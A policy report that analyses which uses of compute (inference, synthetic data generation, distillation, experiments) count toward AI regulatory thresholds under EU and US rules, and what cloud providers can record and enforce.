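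The compute used for inference may grow less than the number of tokens, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and needs fewer FLOP per token. Suppose both models balanced size and data to make the best use of their training compute. Parameters and training tokens then grow in proportion, so a tenfold difference in training compute means about a threefold difference in parameters. The smaller model would use about a third of the FLOP per token, so 14.4 times as many tokens would take only about 4.6 times as much compute. Real models depart from this balance, so the figure is only an illustration. A regulator who wants to compare training with inference still needs to measure both in the same unit.

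The amount of extra inference needed to make up for less training also depends on the task. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger took nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher on every test at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much from each extra token as the smaller one did. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. For some of the hardest tasks, extra inference may therefore be a poor substitute for training.

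For these reasons, a customer probably couldn't make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform as well as one trained with 10^27. Smaller gaps are easier to close. At the ratio in the GPQA data, a model trained with half as much compute as another would need only about 2.2 times as many tokens to match it. A developer could therefore keep training compute just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and offer customers a setting that uses more tokens to make up the difference in performance.

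This evidence has limits. Test scores must level off as they approach 100 per cent, whatever the model can do on other tasks. The data also cover only the token budgets people have tried, and gains might continue for longer if someone ran many copies of a model on a problem and combined their work.

An overseer could not tell from a total for external use whether customers were closing such gaps. A trillion tokens a day could be a billion chats of 1,000 tokens each or 100,000 tasks of 10 million tokens each. An overseer concerned about capability would learn more from how many tokens go to the longest tasks and how many accounts run them. Providers could calculate both figures from records they already have, without handing over any individual request.

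### Distillation through another company's service

External use of a model can also be part of training another one. A customer can distil a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. To the company that serves the rival's model, these questions look like ordinary paid requests.

The US government says that Chinese companies have distilled US AI models on a large scale. According to an NSA announcement, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports the agencies' claim that these companies obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The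 agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and thought that the Chinese government probably knew of them. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. It also said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to its own efforts, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*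 (2026).

The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The agencies made factual claims about six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. In its statement, as Xinhua reported it, the commerce ministry rejected the accusations as a whole and defended distillation, but did not address these details. The public cannot check the agencies' claims because the American companies hold the usage records, and those records could not settle whether distillation is acceptable.

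Compute totals would be almost useless for detecting distillation at this scale. Suppose a company obtained 10 billion tokens from the invented developer's model. Generating those tokens would take about 2×10^21 FLOP, and the developer's other customers use that many tokens every fifteen minutes. Training a model of the same size once on the 10 billion tokens would take 6×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the invented developer's pre-training run. If distillation is the core of a company's strategy, the reason must be the quality of the data. Answers that show a strong model reasoning or working as an agent can be valuable in the later stages of training, where developers use far less text than in pre-training.

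Training a model on answers bought from a competitor's model also distorts both companies' compute figures. The competitor counts the compute used to generate the answers as external use. The buyer did not run the inference, so its own records include only the training compute.

Records of individual accounts are more promising. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, so a cloud partner can notice unusual use of a developer's models. But a company can spread its requests over many accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo that said foreign firms had done this with proxy accounts. A company would do this to avoid attention rather than to get enough tokens, because the limits Ansari lists for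 Anthropic's customers let a single account in one of the higher tiers send up to 10 million input tokens a minute, or about 14 billion a day.

Even a complete record of an account's token use may not show whether the customer is distilling the model or just using it heavily. A software company that tests its product every night also sends thousands of similar requests. To tell the two apart, the provider might have to compare the text of requests across accounts, which requires its most sensitive records. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, it would have to make the comparison as requests arrived.

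Distillation of open-weight models is even harder to observe. The Chinese commerce ministry's countercharge concerned models that anyone can download. If an American company distilled one on its own chips, it would count the work as inference during training, but the Chinese developer would have no account, token count or bill as evidence.

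## Which uses a compute report must count

A law that depends on training compute needs a rule for which computations count. That rule can determine whether the law applies to a developer that generates much of its own training data. The European Commission published a detailed rule in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. American laws and bills mostly define training compute in a sentence or two, without mentioning generated data.

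### The EU's general rule

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, so its developer may still have these duties.

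Under Recital 111 of the Act, cumulative compute covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's general rule is therefore that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. A provider that trains on private synthetic data should count the forward passes that produced the data, including those for text it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to get the 10.

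The invented developer is in the same position. It generated ten trillion tokens and kept one trillion, so it has to count the full 2×10^24 FLOP of generation. This raises its total from 9.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, to 1.16×10^25, which is above it. If the developer finishes pre-training before it starts generating data, it crosses the threshold halfway through the generation, while no parameters are changing. Its customers use 7.3×10^25 FLOP, more than six times the model's counted compute, but none of that counts because it comes after deployment and does not improve the model.

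The European Commission uses a narrower count for a lower threshold. According to its website, it generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. For this threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a company trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens generated by a model ten times larger. Training takes 6×10^22 FLOP and generating the data takes 2×10^23. The small model falls below the threshold, although producing it took 2.6×10^23 FLOP in total.

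The Commission raised the level of this criterion during drafting. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the working paper gave 10^22 FLOP as an example. The Commission said it raised the level because its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, which gives providers a strong reason to follow them. The Commission can amend or withdraw them, and it expects its list of exclusions to change with the technology.

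### Estimating the amount

A provider can use either of the two methods described earlier, starting from the hardware or from the model. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the hardware formula to each period and adds the results. The provider counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers.

A developer can usually estimate the compute used to generate data more accurately from the number of tokens generated and the size of the model that wrote them than from hardware time. Suppose the invented developer knows only that generation took 5.6 million H100-hours. That is 2×10^24 FLOP at 10 per cent utilisation, but half as much at 5 per cent and twice as much at 20 per cent, so the trained model's total could be anywhere from 1.06×10^25 to 1.36×10^25 FLOP. If the developer knows the token count and model size, it can calculate the 2×10^24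 FLOP directly.

The Commission's shortcut for training, 6 × P × D, ignores the compute a model uses to compare tokens with one another. According to a footnote, this is acceptable if the model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. The footnote appears to be mistaken, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the annex cites uses the model's width in this comparison, not its parameter count. Width is the number of values that represent each token, typically in the thousands. As written, the footnote would allow a model with 100 billion parameters to use the shortcut even with inputs of 100 billion tokens. A developer that trains on very long texts could therefore follow the footnote and still undercount its compute.

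### The 30 per cent margin

A provider's figure has to be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. If the true compute is C and the reported figure is R, then

C / 1.3 ≤ R ≤ C / 0.7

The invented developer used 1.16×10^25 FLOP, so it could acceptably report anything from 8.9×10^24 to 1.66×10^25 FLOP. The lower part of this range is below the EU threshold of 10^25. A model must use more than 1.3×10^25 FLOP for every estimate within the margin to exceed the threshold. The invented developer would reach that amount if it generated 17 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion.

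The margin is also wider than the effect of counting generated data. If the developer left generation out and reported 9.6×10^24, the true figure would be only 21 per cent higher. A regulator that checked only the size of the error would have no grounds to object.

The developer would still have broken the rule, because the margin allows for uncertainty and does not let a provider choose the most convenient number. The Commission introduced the margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete, and it expects them to document their methods, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer with complete token logs could hardly claim that 8.9×10^24 was its best judgement. For a model close to the threshold, the regulator therefore needs to see the calculation as well as the total.

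### What the Commission leaves out

The annex exempts compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, run tests that do not improve the model, do research that helps only through what people learn from it, train parent and auxiliary models, and repeat calculations to save memory. Some of these exemptions are better justified than others.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. That reason is convincing for text collected from the web, since a developer can't know which pages a model wrote or how large the model was, but not for data the developer generated itself. Read literally, the exemption would let the invented developer publish the trillion tokens it selected and stop counting the 2×10^24 FLOP used to produce them, including the compute for the nine trillion it never published. This would bring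 its total below the threshold. Few companies would do this lightly because publication would help competitors, but the Commission could close the gap by limiting the exemption to data that someone else generated.

The compute used to generate private data is harder to count when the data comes from another company. A developer that buys answers from a competitor's model should include the forward passes that produced them, since the answers are not public, but it usually doesn't know the model's size. The compute for 10 billion tokens would be too small to matter, while the compute for several trillion could determine the result.

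Tests such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, are exempt if they are "purely diagnostic". The exemption is sensible because a company near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less. Because of the word "purely", the exemption would not cover AlphaGo Zero's matches between versions or the attempts that *sGPO* uses to choose training problems.

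The research exemption is probably the largest. It covers exploratory projects and failed experiments in generating data, provided that they improve the model only through lessons that people learn. The exemption is practical because one experiment can help with every model a company trains afterwards, so there is no natural way to assign its compute to any of them. But it can leave most of a developer's research compute out of the count, since final training runs are often a small part of that compute.

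A failed experiment can also be hard to tell from rejected data. Suppose the invented developer generates its ten trillion tokens in ten batches of a trillion, with a slightly different prompt for each, and trains on the best batch. If the other nine are rejected data, all the compute used for generation counts. If they are failed experiments, only 2×10^23 FLOP of it counts, and the total is 9.8×10^24, just below the threshold. The Commission's example suggests that the other nine batches should count if the developer needed them to choose the best one.

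AI agents make this exemption harder to apply. If an agent runs an experiment, reads the result and changes the training program itself, the model has improved without a person learning anything. The exemption would not cover that experiment, so the general rule would seem to require the developer to count it. If agents handled a quarter of the invented developer's experiments this way, its total would rise from 1.16×10^25 to 1.41×10^25 FLOP. Two companies could run the same experiments and report different totals because one had automated more of its research. It is also unclear whether the agent's own inference should count.

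The exemption for parent models matters most for distillation. The developer counts the compute used to generate training data with a parent model, but not the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9×10^25 FLOP, and keeps it in-house. The company then uses this parent to generate a trillion tokens and trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on them. The new model's count is 2.6×10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, even though it was trained on the output of a model far above the threshold.

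One reason to leave the parent out is that its training run would otherwise be counted again for every model that learned from it. Another is that a company using someone else's parent may not know how much compute that run took. But the Commission would require the company to include the parent's training if the new model started from the parent's parameters instead of learning from its outputs. This difference is easier to defend when the parent is on the market and subject to the Act itself than when the company keeps it for internal use.

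The compute used to train auxiliary models is exempt. These include reward models, which grade a model's answers, and value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going. The exemption leaves out little compute if these models are small. For example, training a grader with 100 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2×10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of the invented developer's count. The exemption does not mention running a grader during reinforcement learning, so that compute appears to fall under the general rule. The Commission may need to revisit the exemption as developers use more compute to train graders.

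The memory exemption is the easiest to justify. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and developers often discard these to save memory and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise training compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token without changing the finished model. A developer using the hardware formula has to be careful, because the utilisation it measures can include the repeated work.

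### The problem of tracing generated data

Developers can object that they cannot reliably trace the compute behind a final data set. They filter generated text, remove duplicates and mix the rest with other sources. One batch may end up in several models, and another may come from a team that has since changed its software or deleted its logs. They argue that a figure for the compute used to generate data might look exact but would be mostly guesswork, and that a rule counting only parameter updates would be easier to apply consistently.

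Under the Commission's rule, a developer needs to know which generation jobs supplied the data set and how much compute each job used, including compute that produced rejected text. This is less than the objection suggests, because the developer doesn't have to trace each sentence from the model that wrote it to the final data set. The 30 per cent margin also allows for some missing records. If the hypothetical developer could document only half of its generation, its total would still be 1.06×10^25 FLOP.

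Morrison and colleagues were able to report the chip-hours used to generate Olmo 3's synthetic data, which is some evidence that such records are feasible. The Allen Institute had an easier task than most companies, because it generated that data on a separate supercomputer. A company that generates data on the same chips that serve its customers would have to label its jobs as it ran them.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for rules of this kind. They aim for accounting that leaves little room for gaming, does not discourage companies from reducing risks, and works consistently across companies and jurisdictions. The objection about tracing is based on consistency, but a general exemption for generated data would make gaming easier. A company could lower its count by moving work from training to generation,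 and it would have little reason to keep good records. The same aims support the Commission's exemption for safety tests.

The objection is stronger for data that a company reuses. If a company trains three models on one batch of generated data, the general rule seems to require it to count all the compute used to generate that batch toward each model, since all of it contributed to each one. This makes sense for judging one model's capabilities. But someone who added up the three reports to estimate the company's total compute would count the generation three times.

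If the invented developer trained its next model on a full year of customers' conversations, it would be using private, model-written text that took 7.3×10^25 FLOP to generate. Counting that compute as synthetic data generation would take the next model far over the threshold. The developer could answer that it ran the inference to serve customers, and that Recital 111 covers activities intended to improve the model. The Commission does not address this case. One solution would be to count the compute according to the developer's original purpose in generating the text, and to report the text's later use in training separately.

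### American definitions

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" towards its threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and follows California's definition closely. Neither law has an equivalent of the Commission's annex.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, uses almost the same words as SB 53 but refers to any other "substantial modification". The bill defines that term elsewhere as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Changes like these can take almost no compute. The term would be a weak basis for including data generation because its definition concerns deployment, although the phrase alone suggests a general category for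 further training.

| Use | EU guidelines | SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates | Count | Count |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Count under the general rule | Probably count, as part of reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected text | Not mentioned |
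| Experiments that only teach people something | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Internal use by research agents | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| External use | Does not count | Does not count |

The hypothetical developer's model is far below 10^26 FLOP with or without data generation, so none of the American definitions would cover it. The definitions' wording would matter for a developer that used ten times as much compute for both training and data generation, because its total would be 1.16×10^26 FLOP with data generation and 9.6×10^25 FLOP without it.

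A state could argue that the items in the definition are only examples, and that a model "trained using" a quantity of compute also depends on the compute that generated the synthetic data it learned from. The developer could answer that generating text is not training in the ordinary sense, and that European legislators named synthetic data when they wanted to include it. The developer's reading seems closer to the definition's wording, though a court could also consider the laws' purpose.

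This uncertainty gives developers a way to reduce their counts. Reinforcement learning requires rollouts, so it would be hard to argue that they are separate from it. But a developer could have a model attempt many problems, store the successful attempts and fine-tune on them a month later. The steps are similar, but the developer could describe the attempts as data generation. Generation can take most of the FLOP in this kind of training, so most of the compute could go uncounted.

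Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. Those improvements generally let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in committee. Its Democratic co-sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since put forward a revised version. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the revision as the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals and say it contains no binding federal safety standards.

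### Regular reports in the United States

The federal government came closer to requiring compute reports in 2024 than it has since. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that were doing either of two things or planned to within six months. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring or possessing a cluster with fast internal networks and a theoretical speed of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating.

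The bureau based the proposal on an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. Unlike a limit on training runs, the rule's cluster threshold could not have been avoided by changing the workload, because a cluster's rated speed is the same whether it trains a model, generates data or serves customers. But the government would have learned from the reports mainly that the hardware existed.

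| Rule | Figure for the invented developer | Does it exceed the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | 1.16×10^25 | Yes |
| EU, if generation did not count | 9.6×10^24 | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and July FRONTIER Act, 10^26 operations | At most 1.16×10^25 | No |
| 2024 proposal, training run of 10^26 operations | At most 1.16×10^25 | No |
| 2024 proposal, cluster of 10^20 operations a second | About 2.8×10^19 for its average fleet | No |

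The newest federal proposals focus on testing and approving models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to report compute in either proposal, but their comparison is short and could easily have omitted one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act's outline, includes plans for safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, but does not mention compute.

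The SAFE AI Act could still lead to compute reports. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and a company could not show that it had kept to a limit on compute without measuring it. Unlike the definition in SB 53, the word "inputs" is broad enough to cover data generation, experiments and research agents.

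*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an announcement from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a narrower bill that would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven research, including estimates of work completed without human review. Compute could be among those figures, but the announcement does not list it.

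### A separate limit for post-training

Legislators could set a second threshold for compute used after pre-training, so that heavy reinforcement learning would bring a model under the rules even if its base model was small. The EU already has a similar threshold for companies that modify other companies' models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A customer would have to fine-tune the invented developer's model on about 6.4 trillion tokens to reach that level.

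A one-third rule would give mixed results if applied to a developer's own work. Reflection used more than twice as many chip-days for Beam's reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so Beam would easily qualify. The final stages of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 9 per cent as many chip-hours as its base model, so they would not qualify. The invented developer's synthetic data, including the training on it, took 29 per cent as much compute as pre-training, so it would fall just short.

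Developers could easily move the boundary between pre-training and post-training. If the invented developer mixed its trillion synthetic tokens into the pre-training data, it could report no post-training. A separate limit for post-training would work better as a signal that a model had changed enough to need new tests than as a measure of how much compute went into it.

### Duties based on company size

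A company's size is harder to adjust than the boundary between two stages of training. The July FRONTIER Act has two size tiers, both measured over the preceding three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Companies in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that linking coverage to substantial research spending spares smaller companies unnecessary regulation.

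Revenue mostly reflects external use of compute. Development spending covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, and its definition is broad enough to include experiments and synthetic data. At $2 per million tokens, the invented developer's customers would pay about $730 million a year, enough to pass SB 53's $500 million revenue test. Its training, data generation and experiments would cost about $50 million a year at $2 per H100-hour. Unless it spent heavily on staff and other development costs, it would fall well short of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for development spending.

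Neither law would cover the invented developer anyway, because the size tests apply only to companies that have started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The size tests narrow coverage but don't replace the compute threshold, so the question of which compute to count remains.

Requiring revenue as well as spending also misses companies that use their models only internally. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but sold nothing would not count as a large developer under the July bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft required revenue above $50 million before a company counted as a frontier developer at all, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large ones. A test that a company could meet through either revenue or spending would be better for overseeing internal use.

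Spending tests can also miss capable developers with low costs. Based on the research and development compute they disclosed, Z.ai, MiniMax or both might not reach $1 billion, even counting three years of spending and including staff costs.

### Reporting every use

A report could instead divide all of a company's compute by purpose, with a line for each use, as in the invented developer's ledger. The company would not have to decide which model each experiment had helped, and the report would still count compute that fell outside a definition of training. A regulator could still apply a training threshold to the relevant lines.

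California legislators are considering something close to this. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would require the largest developers to publish reports on their models' capabilities, surveys of their employees and how they allocate compute. It would also cap the share of compute each could use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations, which makes their criticisms of it more credible.

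One criticism is that the bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose all the invented developer's internal use is for research, training and experiments run at 30 per cent utilisation, and all inference runs at 10 per cent. If the developer counts the operations its chips performed, research and development accounts for 28 per cent of its compute. If it multiplies each chip's rated speed by the hours it ran, the share is 18 per cent, because inference for customers takes more chip time per operation. Under a 25 per cent cap, the developer would exceed the limit by the first method and comply by the second.

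Lifland and colleagues add that a developer could lower its reported share by assigning different types of chip to different jobs. A company with several types of chip would have more room to do this than one with a single type. If developers reported the operations, chip-hours and type of chip for each use, overseers could see such choices, though a law with a cap would still have to specify one measure.

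The bill also keeps a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It covers a company only if the company has trained a model above that threshold and spent over $1 billion in a year on frontier research and development. The cap, and a waiting period before companies may use new models for research, apply only to models above the threshold. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies could avoid these limits by using smaller models for research, since newer small models can outperform older large ones. They also point out that a startup could do research with a large developer's model without the compute counting towards the developer's cap. The developer would record that research as external use.

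A full ledger would contain more commercially sensitive information than a single training figure, so a regulator might have to keep parts of it confidential. Companies would also need rules for jobs with more than one purpose, such as a coding session whose transcript later becomes training data. The simplest rule is to enter each job once, under its purpose when it ran, and to note any later use in training without adding the compute again. The EU's cumulative total for a model could then use the same entries, including the compute that generated its training data, while the company's overall total would count each operation only once.

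## What cloud providers can see and control

A regulator could check a developer's compute report against the records of the cloud provider that rents it chips. Heim and colleagues interviewed cloud providers and read their privacy policies to find out what the providers record.

### The provider's view of a customer

Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100s for ninety days. The provider knows the company's name, its bank details and where its staff log in from. It also knows which chips the company has, where they are and how long it has used them, because the bill depends on this. To keep the cluster working, the provider measures the machines' power draw and the traffic between them, and it meters the data that enters and leaves. Some providers also record how hard each chip's processor and memory are working.

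A dishonest customer can falsify some of these records more easily than others. It can give a false name or hide its location. It can also change its power draw and network traffic by running its program differently, though this would probably slow the program down. Heim and colleagues think a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the number of chips and hours it uses.

Those two numbers are enough to set an upper limit on what the company can train on the cluster. At their full 16-bit rating, 5,000 H100s would perform 3.8×10^25 FLOP in ninety days, or 1.2×10^25 at 30 per cent utilisation. The company could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but would need more chips to reach California's threshold of 10^26.

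Providers' terms generally let their staff look at a customer's code, data or model parameters only when the customer permits it, when they need to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. A provider that sells access to a model also has token records, but a customer that rents chips and runs its own software keeps those records itself.

Confidential computing can further limit what the provider sees. Some recent chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. The provider can still count the chips and measure their power draw. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually use the same hardware to prove one fact about a job, such as which data set it used, without revealing anything else. That would require measurements the customer could not tamper with.

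### Four roles

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help governments stop money laundering. They described four roles for providers, and the United States has since adopted parts of three.

| Role | What the provider would do | US measures |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from theft | Security standards for approved data centres in certain countries |
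| Record-keeping | Keep records of customers and their compute use | Proposed in January 2024 but not finalised |
| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether they describe their workloads accurately | Identity checks as a condition of some chip exports |
| Enforcing | Refuse, limit or end service | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the security standards in October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a data centre that meets strict physical and cybersecurity requirements can get approval in advance, and US exporters can then send it chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Heim and colleagues thought providers' ordinary security was probably adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against state-backed hackers.

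Verifying goes further than record-keeping because the provider has to look for discrepancies. If training a single large model would trigger a legal duty, a customer might say that it is training ten small ones. The provider would check whether the traffic between the machines looked like ten separate jobs. None of the US measures in the table appears to require this kind of check.

Providers can easily enforce a rule against a customer by closing its account, but they cannot block a particular model because they don't know which model a customer is running.

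All of these measures concern foreign customers or chip exports. None would require Microsoft or Amazon to tell the US government how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic uses, or what the compute is used for.

### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer rule makes a provider establish who its customers are before serving them. For the company renting 5,000 H100s, a full version would have four steps:

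1. The provider checks the company's legal identity against official documents. For a cluster this large, it also finds out who ultimately owns or controls the company.
2. It keeps this information together with a record of the chips the company rents.
3. If the company does something the law specifies, such as starting a very large training run, the provider reports it to the government.
4. The provider refuses or ends service if the company cannot prove its identity or the government has barred it.

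The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 that covered all four steps, but only for foreign customers. US providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign persons who opened or kept accounts, and to have a written programme for doing so. National Law Review compares this programme to the information banks keep on their customers. Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024) says providers would also have had to certify their compliance every year.

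Providers would also have reported foreign customers they knew to be training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could have banned or set conditions on serving customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). An American company could have rented the same 5,000 chips without any of these checks. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the rules to American customers with enough compute to train the most advanced models.

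The proposal has not taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archive entry based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as not enacted, and the department does not appear to have issued a final version since. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021, so the department may still be able to revive them.

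US export policy now includes a narrower duty. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter that wants to send certain AI chips to China to show, among other things, that the buyer will screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS therefore relies on a buyer in another country to carry out the checks.

These rules suit companies that rent clusters better than people who send requests to a model. Ansari points out that a company training a model is usually a large, identifiable customer that commits to a long job, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. A provider can investigate the owners of a company that rents 5,000 chips, but it could hardly investigate everyone who uses a chatbot.

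### US law on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could often rent one legally in another country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export controls did not cover providing cloud computing capacity, a position it reaffirmed in 2014.

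A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would change this by giving BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS argues in its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

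A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

BIS issued its own rule without waiting for Congress, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

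The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is about 760 H100s. The US reporting proposal of September 2024 would have applied to clusters about 130 times larger. At 30 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 7×10^24 FLOP in a year, which is below even the EU's threshold.

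To apply this rule, a provider needs to know how many chips it provides and where its customers and their parent companies are based, but not whether the customers are training models or running them. BIS also counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites.

The legal basis for licensing remote access is less clear. In December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) announced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act and said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign companies trained models through remote access. The November rule instead requires a licence to export or transfer the chips, including when an operator changes their use.

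Chips that already serve Chinese companies are a harder case. Their operators must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's main leverage is over the operators' future chip purchases. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the limit.

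### From simple thresholds to classifiers

A provider looking for large training runs could start by ruling out most of its customers based on how many chips they rent. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in ninety days takes about 38,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 for the same period and utilisation, which is hard to reconcile with the chip's 16-bit rating. Very few customers rent even the lower number.

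For the remaining customers, the provider could look at how the chips behave. A large pre-training run keeps thousands of chips working at a steady rate for weeks. The machines exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. Forty separate jobs on the same number of chips would look different.

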